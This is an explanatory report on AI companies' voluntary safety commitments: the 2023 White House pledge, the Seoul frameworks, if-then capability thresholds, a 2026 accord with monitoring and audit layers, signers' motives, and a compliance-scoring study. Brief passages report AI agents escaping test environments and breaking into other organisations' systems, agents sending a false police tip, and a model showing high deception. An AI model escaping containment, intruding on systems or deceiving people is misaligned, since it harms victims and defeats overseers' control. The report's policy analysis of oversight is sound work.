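# Voluntary safety commitments by AI companies: who adopts them, whether they last, and whether economic or moral arguments work better

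## What is a voluntary safety commitment?

A voluntary safety commitment is a public promise that an AI company makes about its future conduct when no law requires it to. Companies have promised to test their most capable models for dangerous abilities, to guard those models against theft, to publish the test results, and in some cases to stop training or releasing a model they cannot make safe. The best-known promises date from 2023 or later, when general-purpose models such as OpenAI's GPT-4 had already reached the public and the US Congress had passed no law on their safety. Officials presented these promises as a stopgap, and in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the signatories state that they intend to keep their promises until regulations on substantially the same issues come into force.

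### Joint pledges, safety frameworks and single pledges

That White House text is a joint pledge: one document that several companies sign, usually with a government. Seven companies agreed to it in July 2023 (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI). They made eight commitments:

1. to have their own staff and outsiders attack their models in search of dangerous behaviour, a practice known as red-teaming;
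2. to share information about risks, and about attempts to get round safeguards, with one another and with governments;
3. to protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make a model work, against thieves and disloyal insiders;
4. to reward outsiders who find and report flaws;
5. to mark AI-generated sound and images so that users can recognise them;
6. to publish reports on the abilities, limits and test results of significant new models;
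7. to give priority to research on societal risks such as bias and loss of privacy;
8. to build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

The last of these is hardly a safety measure, and some of the others described what the companies were already doing. The law firm Slaughter and May noted at the time that the signatories already red-teamed their models before release, and that the pledge didn't specify what the testing should involve or who should do it. Where a commitment mentioned particular models, it covered only those more powerful overall than any then on the market, which excluded GPT-4. Eight more companies, including Nvidia, IBM and Adobe, signed in September 2023, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary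 Commitments to the White House?* (2025) records that the White House reworded the scope for this second round and dropped the comparison with the industry frontier. Anyone checking compliance therefore has to decide first which models are covered.

The larger gap was that the pledge did not specify how red-teaming results should affect the decision to release a model, as Ee and O'Brien noted in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*. A company could find something alarming in its tests, release the model anyway, and still have kept its promise to test.

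A safety framework is meant to close that gap. It is a company's published policy on how it will detect and limit severe risks from its most capable models. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. The governments of the UK and South Korea made such frameworks a general expectation at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each signatory agreed to publish a framework before the next summit, in France (full text in AGORA, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). The framework would set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable, explain which safeguards would keep the risks below them, and say what the company would do if a model crossed one. The companies promised that, "in the extreme", they would not develop or deploy a model if no safeguard could bring the risk down. They also promised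 to give the framework adequate staff and resources, and to be open with the public about how they implemented it.

The Seoul text is a joint pledge in which each company mainly promises to write further commitments of its own. The resulting frameworks vary. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a non-profit that works on AI evaluations, compared the twelve frameworks that companies had published by December 2025. All twelve contained safeguards for deployment and some arrangement for accountability. Nine defined capability levels that would call for new safeguards, nine had conditions for halting a release, and eight had conditions for halting development.

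Companies also make single pledges, of a resource or of one specific practice, outside any larger policy. In July 2023, in OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company promised 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date", over four years, to the problem of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. A percentage looks easy to check. But OpenAI gave no figure for the total, no schedule within the four years, and no rule for which work would count, since it expected many teams besides the new one to contribute. (Half a dozen people familiar with the new team's work told Fortune (2024) that it never received the computing power.)

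The word "voluntary" is less accurate than it was when companies first made these commitments. California's Senate Bill 53, which METR quotes, now requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) responded to such laws with a separate document, its Frontier Governance Framework, and said its older framework includes practices that go beyond current legal requirements. Large developers covered by the Californian law can still choose how much to promise beyond the legal minimum.

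### How an if-then commitment works

Most safety frameworks center on a conditional promise. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a primer from the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, gives the general form: if a model has capability X, then safeguards Y must be in place, and the company will delay release or development if it needs time to implement them. The usual example concerns biological weapons, and OpenAI adopted a version of it in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025).

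The condition is a capability threshold, which OpenAI labels "High". A model reaches this threshold if it can give a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what tools available in 2021 could offer.

Testers then check whether the model has crossed the line. They can't run the direct experiment, which would give some novices the model and others only a search engine and textbooks, then count how many in each group produced and released a weapon, so they use substitutes. The Carnegie Endowment describes laboratory tasks with a harmless stand-in for the pathogen, which are slow and expensive, and question-and-answer tests, which are cheap and much more common. OpenAI starts with automated tests covering five stages, from idea to release of the agent, and decides in advance which scores suggest the model may have crossed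 the line. Its reviewers can then ask for more, such as expert red-teaming or laboratory studies.

If a model fails a test that is easier than the real task, it probably cannot do the real task, but passing doesn't show that it can. Even a failure can be misleading, because a different prompt or better tools might have revealed an ability the testers missed. OpenAI tries to account for this by testing a version of the model that rarely refuses and treating the result as a lower bound on the model's abilities.

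If the model reaches the threshold, OpenAI commits to putting safeguards against misuse in place before release (training the model to refuse, monitoring users, restricting access) and to protecting the weights from theft. If the safeguards are missing or too weak, the company does not release the model. A higher threshold, "Critical", covers a model that could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new agent, or could carry out the whole production cycle without human help. If a model reaches that threshold, OpenAI is to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. A pause pledge is a promise to stop training or releasing a model when the required safeguards are not ready.

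People who disagree about the danger can both agree to tie safeguards to danger thresholds, which is much of the appeal of doing so. Someone who expects dangerous models soon gets safeguards soon, while someone who thinks they are decades away expects to pay for little more than some testing. The weak points are the judgement calls, and at OpenAI no outside body has a vote on them. A committee of the company's leaders judges whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards suffice, the company's leadership accepts or rejects its advice, and a committee of the board oversees them.

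OpenAI may also lower its own requirements if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided that doing so does not meaningfully add to the overall risk, that OpenAI says so publicly, and that it stays more protective than the rival. This is called a competitor clause. The Carnegie Endowment primer recommends one for early voluntary promises, because careful companies could otherwise lose the race to careless ones. It also warns that, in the long run, nobody should expect voluntary commitments to stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities.

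### Adoption, implementation and persistence

Asking whether voluntary commitments "work" combines separate questions about adoption, implementation and persistence. A company adopts a commitment by signing a joint pledge or publishing a safety framework, and implements it by doing what the text requires. The commitment persists if neither the text nor the practice weakens over the following years.

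Larkfield, an invented company, publishes a framework in 2024 promising outside testers ten working days with the final version of every new model before release. It keeps this promise for a year. Then, with a rival about to launch, Larkfield gives the testers three days with an unfinished version. It releases the model on time and leaves the framework unchanged. A researcher who compares the 2024 and 2025 texts finds them identical and reports that the commitment has held, even though Larkfield broke its promise.

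Suppose instead that Larkfield's lawyers worry that a court might one day enforce the promise, so they change "will have ten working days" to "will normally have an opportunity to test". In the same month, the head of safety puts the testers on a standing contract, and from then on they spend four weeks with each final model. The same researcher marks Larkfield down for weakening its policy, even though its models now get more scrutiny than ever before.

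Organisation theorists call it decoupling when an organisation formally adopts a policy but does not follow it in daily practice, as in Larkfield's rushed release. Decoupling can happen even when managers intend to follow the policy, because a deadline is pressing, the safety team has lost its budget, or one department wrote the policy and another has never read it.

Under an if-then commitment, a company has little to implement except the tests until a model comes near the threshold, so a spotless record may mean only that the condition has not yet been met. In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI wrote that its most advanced models were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas like biology or cybersecurity. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability in Astra, a model then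 in development.

What followed looks more like Larkfield's second story than its first. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published eleven days later, reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on the company's latest models intended for release, stricter isolation of its training and testing systems, and much wider monitoring. It cited the Astra results and a recent security incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, as the reasons. The framework kept its old wording. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI was still rewriting the document, most of which dates back to 2023. Anyone tracking only the text would have missed the large changes in practice that OpenAI reported that month.

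### What outsiders can see

Almost every claim about what AI companies do to meet their safety commitments relies on the companies' own accounts. The texts of the commitments are easy to find. METR's *Published company policies* collects them version by version, and lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy alone, from v1.0 in September 2023 to v3.4. But tests, security measures and release decisions happen inside the companies, and the commitments allow companies to withhold information about them. The Seoul signatories committed to public transparency except where it would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit. OpenAI may redact or summarise its disclosures to protect safety or intellectual property, and it brings in outside evaluators when it judges that a release warrants them and when they are available.

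These exceptions have a sensible purpose, since publishing a full account of how a model helps with a pathogen would be dangerous. But a company can also use them to withhold embarrassing details, and outsiders cannot tell whether a withheld detail was dangerous or embarrassing. The public learns about companies' conduct mostly from the companies' own disclosures, and occasionally from leaks or accidents.

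Compliance scores based on public evidence primarily measure disclosure, so a company that tests thoroughly but publishes nothing gets the same zero as a company that does not test. Disclosing a problem can even lower a company's score. In August 2026, OpenAI volunteered that its earlier monitoring had not covered all the training and other runs in which models used tools, and a rival that had the same gap but did not disclose it would have looked better. Some promises also produce more public evidence than others. A reward scheme for outside bug-hunters is almost necessarily public, whereas a good programme against insider theft should leave very little public evidence, so a company's total depends partly on how many visible items the scorer includes. When a score falls from one year to the next, the company may be behaving worse or may just be publishing less.

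Some promises cannot be checked. *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes through the eight numbered paragraphs of the Seoul text to see which companies already complied, and sets two aside as "too meta to evaluate". The post acknowledges that even for the other six, this check does not show where a company has set its thresholds or whether its safeguards are good enough, and that these are most of what matters. It also warns that a company could publish a basically meaningless framework and people might not notice.

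Written commitments are still useful. Any OpenAI employee can report a suspected violation of the company's framework, but only because its rules are written down. If those rules become vaguer, employees can report less, so weakening the text is a loss even in a year when the company's practice is good.

Motives are harder to observe than conduct, but the arguments that companies and governments give for a promise are public. Business-case framing means arguing for a safety measure because it benefits the company, through lower costs, a better reputation, more sales or avoided regulation. Moral framing means arguing for it because it is right or owed to others, whether or not the company benefits. The White House used both in its July 2023 pledge, which opens with the companies' "profound obligation" to make their products safe and later recommends red-teaming as "essential for building successful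 products".

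## Which companies sign, and why?

More companies have signed joint pledges than have published safety frameworks. A company can sign a pledge by sending an executive to a ceremony, but a framework takes real work to write, and anyone can later use its text to criticize the company.

### Who has adopted what

Sixteen companies signed the White House commitments in three rounds. Seven signed first, and Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September 2023, according to The Verge's *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord*. In July 2024 the White House (2024) announced that Apple had signed, a few weeks after Apple presented its first generative-AI features. Several of the later signers had no model near the frontier. Adobe, for instance, sells design software, and Scale AI prepared training data for other companies.

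The Seoul commitments also began with sixteen companies, and METR counts four more that joined later. The deadline for publishing a framework was February 2025, and twelve of the twenty had published one by that December. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a report card on AI companies, covers four companies that had no framework by mid-2026: DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Z.ai and Mistral.

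| Company | White House, 2023–24 | Seoul | Framework by December 2025 | White House accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI | July 2023 | May 2024 | yes | yes |
| Amazon, Microsoft | July 2023 | May 2024 | yes | no |
| Inflection | July 2023 | May 2024 | no | no |
| Nvidia | September 2023 | later | yes | yes |
| Cohere | September 2023 | May 2024 | yes | no |
| IBM | September 2023 | May 2024 | no | no |
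| Adobe, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI | September 2023 | no | no | no |
| Apple | July 2024 | no | no | no |
| xAI | no | May 2024 | yes | yes |
| G42, Naver | no | May 2024 | yes | no |
| Magic | no | later | yes | no |
| Mistral, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, Z.ai | no | May 2024 | no | no |
| 01.AI, MiniMax | no | later | no | no |
| Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek | no | no | no | no |

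The French developer Mistral and the Chinese developer Z.ai (which signed as Zhipu AI, its earlier name) both promised at Seoul to write a framework, but neither had one two years later. Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek had not signed any of these commitments. Six of the first seven White House signers later wrote a framework, compared with two of the nine that signed after them, though most of those nine had no frontier model for a framework to cover.

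### The White House accord of September 2026

By the summer of 2026, AI agents had repeatedly escaped their test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" for AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the company signatories: Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, and Elon Musk for xAI, which other reports call SpaceXAI.

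The accord has four layers of control, which Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development* gives almost word for word. Each company that trains and deploys frontier models should:

1. monitor what its models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release, with attention to cyberattacks and to biological and chemical threats, and make sure that the models do not hack into systems or enter them in unintended ways;
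2. give an internal team the power to check that these controls work and that someone fixes the problems;
3. bring in an independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess the same controls;
4. name an independent committee of its board to receive reports from all of them and see that the company acts on what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The text is 308 words long, according to an Associated Press report that KSL carried. It contained no deadlines or penalties and, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, established no common auditor or testing method. Trump told reporters that the agreement was "morally binding".

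Five of the six companies had already signed the 2023 pledge, and the journalist David Sanger (2026) noted that the accord closely resembles it. One large difference is that in 2023 the companies promised to report results to the public, whereas under the accord each company reports them to a committee of its own board. Sarah Myers West, a former adviser to the US Federal Trade Commission, told the Associated Press that the accord lacks the specific guidelines on tests and transparency reports that companies accepted under Biden.

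The accord provides stronger outside scrutiny than the 2023 commitments. The 2023 red-teamers were to attack the models, while an auditor under the accord checks whether the company's own monitoring works and could therefore catch lapses that no test of a finished model would reveal. But the accord's four layers give outside experts no right to blow the whistle, and an auditor who visits once a year and reports only to the board would satisfy the third layer. Sanger nevertheless writes that the companies committed to embed outside experts who can blow the whistle, which is similar to what Amodei had proposed in an essay weeks earlier.

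Zuckerberg called the accord "a significant positive step", and David Sacks, Trump's former chief AI adviser, preferred it to "waiting years for some international agreement". *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Sacks had earlier dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience". Ben Buchanan, who helped write the 2023 pledge and has since consulted for Anthropic, told Sanger that Biden's officials had known even then that pledges alone would not be enough, and that the government now needed to act again. David Robinson, who had recently resigned as a leader on OpenAI's safety team, called the accord "no substitute for hard law". Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, worried that companies could pressure the evaluators they employ or hire.

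### What the signatories had done by December

In October 2026, the Associated Press asked the six companies about their plans. OpenAI was finalising contracts with outside assessors and said it was committed to embedding them. Anthropic was bringing in independent evaluators. Meta pointed to its updated standards for training and releasing its most capable models, and to changes in how its board works. Google referred the reporters to a post in which Pichai wrote that the company tests its models appropriately. Nvidia and xAI did not reply.

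The government began to talk about the voluntary arrangement as if it were mandatory. After Anthropic disclosed that its agents had sent a false tip about a murder case to a Philadelphia police website, the White House told the Associated Press that notifying the authorities and repairing the damage was "not optional". Trump had set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, which held its first official meeting on 15 October. It told the companies to report incidents and warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility", according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reported that at the same meeting it commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers.

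The task force set deadlines when it met the six companies again on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company was to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place by the end of the month. By 31 January 2027 the companies were to have minimum internal standards, and they "will aim" to have a board committee meet to review compliance. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes the news site Semafor's judgement that the meeting "adds heft" to the agreement.

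The December 31 deadline adds some accountability. A company can meet it by signing a contract with an auditor, so an outsider can check in January whether Nvidia has hired one. In September, nobody could have called the lack of an auditor a broken promise. But *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) points out that no date applies to finishing an audit and that a company still faces no penalty for missing a deadline.

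### Government requests and the threat of regulation

Governments organized all three joint pledges in the table, and a government's request fits the record of signatures better than any other candidate motive. If companies sign because officials ask, signatures should follow the political calendar, and companies over which those officials have little influence should stay out. Both happened. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed for Biden in 2023 and for Trump in 2026, even though Trump had revoked Biden's main order on AI on his first day back in office. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published their frameworks in February 2025, the month of the French summit. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, over which Washington had little influence, stayed out.

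A request to sign explains less about what companies do afterward, since by METR's count eight of the twenty Seoul signatories had published nothing. The Seoul request also can't explain Anthropic's framework of September 2023, which came eight months earlier. A list of signatories doesn't show who refused. Eastland reports that nearly two dozen executives attended the lunch at which six signed the accord. Amazon and Microsoft did not sign it, but they may have declined or nobody may have asked them.

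The officials who ask companies to sign could often regulate them instead, so it is hard to tell whether companies sign to please the government or to head off regulation. If the companies that signed in 2023 hoped to prevent regulation altogether, they failed within about three months, when Biden issued an executive order. But the White House said the order built on their commitments, so if they hoped to influence the rules, they were fairly successful.

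AI companies faced the threat of regulation again in 2026, though less of it came from Congress. States had kept passing AI laws despite Trump's efforts to stop them, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS. In a Quinnipiac University poll, more than seven in ten voters said they preferred candidates who back stricter limits on AI, and congressional elections were five weeks away. The FTC had been investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies for weeks, and its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, attended the lunch. Eastland describes the accord as an attempt to "sidestep new government rules".

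However, the newsletter AI Central reports that several signatories had spent that September asking for binding federal rules, and that OpenAI had dropped its opposition to Californian safety bills. The accord itself includes the line "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Companies that wanted no regulation at all would have had little reason to sign a document containing that line.

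The companies that signed may still have wanted mild regulation. *Three Calls Killed America's Latest AI Safety Order*, a critical account of the industry's lobbying, says an industry-funded political committee ran attack ads against the co-sponsor of a New York AI safety bill. The final law, like California's before it, mainly required transparency, whereas earlier drafts had imposed duties to make models safe. A company that opposes all rules and a company that wants weak ones would both sign a voluntary accord. Only their lobbying would differ, and much of that happens in private.

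If companies make safety commitments to prevent regulation, we would also expect them not to bother where a law already exists, because a promise can no longer prevent it. Mistral fits this prediction, since it works under the European Union's AI Act and had no framework of its own. But Mistral is only one company, and it may have had other priorities.

### Do pledges serve the incumbents?

A more suspicious version of the regulation motive is that large companies sign to burden smaller ones. AI Central argues that the largest developers already have safety teams, outside evaluators and board oversight, so the accord's four layers cost them almost nothing. It adds that if a legislature later turns those layers into law, the signatories will already comply with rules they wrote, while smaller companies, independent researchers and developers who release their model weights publicly will have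 to build the same systems from scratch. Ferguson has similarly, and publicly, called the companies' safety campaign a moat against competitors.

This seems right about what could happen, because an audit has a large fixed cost, and fixed costs weigh more heavily on small companies. But it has problems as an explanation of why the six signed.

The first step is doubtful. If every signatory already had all four layers, it would be odd for them to agree in December on deadlines for forming an internal team and hiring an auditor. Some may only have been renaming existing arrangements. But OpenAI, which has one of the larger safety operations, was still finalising its contracts with assessors in October.

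A voluntary promise also burdens only the companies that make it, so until a law follows, signatories are at a disadvantage to their rivals. The moat argument therefore depends entirely on the accord becoming law. AI Central's other complaint, that the accord is weaker than what the signatories had been demanding in public, weakens that argument, because a company that wanted high barriers would want a demanding text. Codifying 308 words of general principle would create a rather low barrier, and perhaps none for small companies, since the accord covers developers of frontier models.

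Not all the signatories stand to gain, either. Nvidia sells chips to small developers as well as large ones, and would lose customers if the small ones gave up. Meta has released the weights of many of its own models. The record of frameworks also fits the theory poorly. Magic, a small start-up, wrote one, as did Cohere and Naver, while the far larger Alibaba did not. A small company can evidently write a framework, though it might not be able to comply with one when a dangerous model arrives.

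### Customers, staff and peers

When signatories explain why they signed, they mention trust more than anything else. They wrote in the accord that each company should develop its technology in a way that "builds trust with customers and the public". Zuckerberg hoped the accord would make people more confident that the technology works as intended, and Pichai wrote about establishing norms to "build public confidence".

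If companies sign to reassure customers, those that sell to cautious organisations should sign early, whether or not they build dangerous models. The September 2023 group seems to fit this pattern, since IBM, Salesforce, Palantir and Cohere sell mainly to businesses and governments, whose purchasing departments like to see assurances. But when all the main competitors have signed the same text, it gives buyers no reason to prefer one of them. Of those four companies, only Cohere went on to publish a framework, so either customers are satisfied with a signature or they never asked for one.

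Companies have to appeal to investors as well as customers. Anthropic was preparing to go public at a valuation that many on Wall Street expected to exceed $2 trillion. The Associated Press reported that when the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for slower development that September, some critics saw it as an attempt to win over investors before the companies' listings.

Companies may sign safety commitments partly to attract and keep staff, who are harder to replace than most customers. More than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies have signed the statement "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, so a company that looked careless would have trouble with many of the people it most needs. OpenAI's 2023 announcement of its 20% computing pledge also advertised jobs on the new team. However,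 the employees who signed the statement asked the US government to support international coordination, rather than asking their employers for more promises, on the grounds that no company can slow down alone.

If companies adopt safety commitments to recruit researchers who worry about AI, the laboratories competing for those researchers should go first. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind did publish the first three frameworks. But these companies also had some of the most capable models and attracted the most attention from regulators, and their leaders had all signed a public statement in May 2023 about the risk of human extinction from AI. It is hard to isolate their motive because almost any motive would explain why they went first.

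The evidence for imitation is clearer, at least where no government had set a common deadline. OpenAI published its framework three months after Anthropic's. In September 2026 Amodei called for outside evaluators inside the companies, and OpenAI soon committed to them as well. The frameworks published in February 2025 are weaker evidence, because companies with the same deadline will publish at about the same time even if they aren't imitating each other.

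### Conviction

Some signatories say they would adopt the controls anyway. The companies wrote in the accord that they considered them "critical to ensuring a safe future for everyone", whether or not anyone required them. In June 2026, Trump ordered a voluntary review of frontier models before release, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed it. OpenAI's Chris Lehane gave a more procedural reason in a statement printed by Fortune (2026), saying that safety frameworks should develop through democratic institutions "to promote accountability and public trust".

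Signing the accord is poor evidence that the signer believes in it. Huang and Trump both signed, though Huang had called fears about AI a "distraction" and Trump had called reports of misbehaving agents a "HOAX". Companies that act from conviction should move before anyone asks and accept disadvantages that their rivals avoid. Anthropic's first framework is some evidence of conviction by that standard. So is OpenAI's decision, reported by Sanger, to stop work days before the accord on a model called GPT-6.1 Astra that had shown high levels of deception. But OpenAI had just been through a summer of embarrassing break-ins by its own agents, so it also had a financial reason to avoid another.

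The Future of Life Institute finds that leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI reassure the public, but their companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation do not match those reassurances. It concludes that stated commitments are an unreliable guide to what companies do.

The record shows that belief is not necessary for signing and that a government's request is not enough to produce a framework. When a leading developer asks for regulation that resembles what it already does, the record does not show whether it is acting from conviction, wants mild rules or wants to burden rivals, because any of these motives would lead it to make the same request. Internal documents might help distinguish them. According to AI Central, the FTC plans to compel executives at OpenAI and Anthropic to testify about how they contain their models and what they disclose, and their sworn answers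 could reveal more about motives than the signing ceremonies have.

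## Do companies do what they signed?

By the end of 2024, the sixteen signatories of the White House commitments had published evidence of doing slightly more than half of what they had promised. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani reached this figure by scoring every signatory on every commitment. It is a rough measure of compliance, because companies earned some points without doing anything and lost others for things they may well have done.

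### How the researchers scored sixteen companies

The White House text doesn't define what would count as keeping a promise, so Wang and colleagues first turned it into 30 yes-or-no questions. For the promise to protect unreleased model weights, they asked separately whether the company stores the weights securely, has a programme to detect disloyal insiders, and limits access to staff who need it. They then scored each company using only what it had published about itself up to 31 December 2024. They ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis, so each company controlled its score through what it chose to publish.

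Two of the researchers separately answered all 30 questions for each of the 16 companies. They agreed on 363 of the 480 answers (75.6%), and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. The team calls this level of agreement substantial, but two people answering yes or no at random would agree about half the time, so the answers are less certain than the yes-or-no format suggests. The researchers attribute the disagreements to the vague wording of the commitments and the uneven detail in companies' documents. Each question is worth 3.3 percentage points, so a difference of one or two questions between companies means little.

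OpenAI came first with 83.3%, or 25 of the 30 points, one ahead of Anthropic. Google scored 76.7%, Microsoft 73.3%, and Amazon and Meta 66.7% each. Of the other ten, only IBM got more than half. Apple came last with 13.3%, though it had signed only five months before the evidence closed. The average was 53.3%, and it hides large differences between commitments:

| Commitment | Questions | Average | Full marks | Zero |
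|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated sound and images | 4 | 92% | 14 companies | Apple |
| Public reports on models | 7 | 64% | Anthropic | none |
| Research on societal risks | 4 | 55% | Google | none |
| Sharing information about risks | 4 | 53% | Anthropic, OpenAI | none |
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% | Anthropic, OpenAI | 6 companies |
| AI for society's problems | 3 | 35% | none | 5 companies |
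| Rewards for outsiders who find flaws | 2 | 34% | Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI | 8 companies |
| Protecting model weights | 3 | 17% or 23% | none, or Palantir | 11 or 10 companies |

All sixteen companies had described what their models can do, which also serves to advertise them. None got the point for helping citizens understand AI. Microsoft had hosted a series about AI's potential with the comedian Trevor Noah, but the researchers didn't count it because it was a one-off.

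### Points that came free

The 92% for marking AI-generated content is high partly because Wang and colleagues gave full marks by default to the half of the companies that made no audio or image models. The other eight averaged about 84%, which is still the best result for any commitment. Most of those eight had joined an industry body that sets a common standard for labelling content, which gave them a ready-made way to keep this promise.

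The average score for model weights is 17% in the abstract, with eleven companies at zero, but 22.9% in the results section. The difference comes from how Palantir was scored. In their score tables, the researchers gave it all three points by default because, as far as they knew, it did not develop frontier models, and that produces the 22.9%. In the text, they list Palantir among the eleven zeros and say that no company got full marks, which fits only the 17%. Leaving Palantir out seems fairest and gives about 18%. Palantir's total across all commitments is 46.7% with the default points and 36.7% without them, which helps explain why the published abstract gives an overall average of 52%, not 53%.

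These default passes add up to 35 points. If we drop them and the questions they were given for, the overall average falls from 53.3% to just under 50%. The top of the ranking hardly changes, but Inflection falls from 37% to 27% and Scale AI from 40% to 31%. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute that ran a similar check of technology companies' pledges on deceptive AI content, marked such cases "not applicable" instead, so it didn't expect a designer of computer processors, for example, to have a policy on fake videos.

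Other points took little effort to earn. All sixteen companies got one for belonging to a large consortium that a US government agency had set up. Some companies got points for things they had done long before the pledge, so the pledge can't have been the reason they did them. Salesforce's point for protecting children rests on a 2019 document about its part in an industry task force, and both of Meta's points for helping with society's problems rest on documents from 2022.

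### What a zero means

A zero here means only that the company disclosed nothing to show it kept the commitment. Just one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, requires companies to publish anything, so a company could keep the other seven in full and still score zero on all of them.

Salesforce reported nineteen internal red-teaming exercises and two external ones, but it scored zero for red-teaming because it didn't make clear which risks the internal exercises covered or how organised the external ones were. Amazon reported that it red-teamed its models but lost a point for not reporting what it found. Amazon's penalty seems more deserved, since it had promised to publish test results.

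Weight security is the hardest commitment to judge, because even a careful company has reason to keep quiet about it. Wang and colleagues accept this but point out that at least one company had publicly satisfied each of the three questions. Anthropic, for instance, had disclosed that it has an insider-risk programme without explaining how it works. The other companies could presumably have disclosed as much, so their silence is weak evidence against them.

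The scores can also overstate compliance. Meta got a point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although the researchers note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. They credited any step in the right direction, even if the company was also doing the opposite. Secrecy lowers the scores, while defaults and generous marking raise them, so the true rate of compliance could be above or below 53%.

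### Did the early signers do better?

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, and the eight that signed that September averaged 44.6%. This could suggest that the companies that volunteer first are the ones that intend to keep their commitments.

But six of those seven also belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for safety in the most advanced models, and those six took the top six places. The seventh, Inflection, was not a member and scored 36.7%, below the average of the companies that signed two months later. One company is weak evidence, particularly this one, because its founder, Mustafa Suleyman, had left to run Microsoft's AI work.

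Membership could raise a company's score directly, because the Forum publishes guidance on how to carry out safety commitments. Membership also raises the score by definition, because the researchers gave members two points for sharing information through the Forum. Leaving out the two questions behind those points narrows the gap between members and other companies only from 34 percentage points to 30.

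The size of a company's frontier AI business might explain the pattern. The six Forum members all built frontier models and had the most to publish about them, while many later signers had little that the commitments covered. Company size alone doesn't explain it, since Apple came last and Anthropic, a far smaller company, came second. The six members also signed early, so sixteen scores aren't enough to tell whether early signing, Forum membership or building frontier models mattered.

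Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better than the second group's. They doubt that extra time made the difference, since both groups had more than fifteen months. Their explanation seems the most plausible, and it implies that the highest scores partly reflect what companies would have done without the pledge.

### What the companies told journalists

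An earlier check, MIT Technology Review's *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What’s changed?* (2024), asked the companies instead. Journalists wrote to the seven original signatories in July 2024. Six sent details of their work, and Inflection declined to comment. The magazine concluded that the pledge had brought better red-teaming and watermarks but "no meaningful transparency or accountability".

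It rated the companies' testing "Good". All six had replied that both their own staff and outsiders probed their models, and some gave details. Anthropic had tested Claude 3.5 with the UK's AI Safety Institute before release, and Microsoft had brought in NewsGuard, which rates news sources, to look for ways of making deepfakes with its image tool. In the later academic scoring, the same six companies averaged 67% for red-teaming, with Amazon and Microsoft getting one point out of three. The researchers wanted published proof that the tests covered the risks in the pledge, which companies' descriptions of their own programmes often didn't provide. Microsoft got no point for outside testing, despite its work with NewsGuard, because its documents didn't make clear whether outside experts had attacked its models.

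The two checks are not fully independent, because Bommasani also reviewed the companies' replies for MIT Technology Review. He objected that Meta, Amazon and Anthropic had reported working with Thorn, a child-safety non-profit, without showing that the work reduced any risk. His study later gave four companies a point for such partnerships, because the White House had set no higher standard. He also said the companies might have taken all these measures without the pledge. Neither check can show whether they would have, because neither compares the signatories with similar companies that didn't sign, or with the signatories' own earlier conduct.

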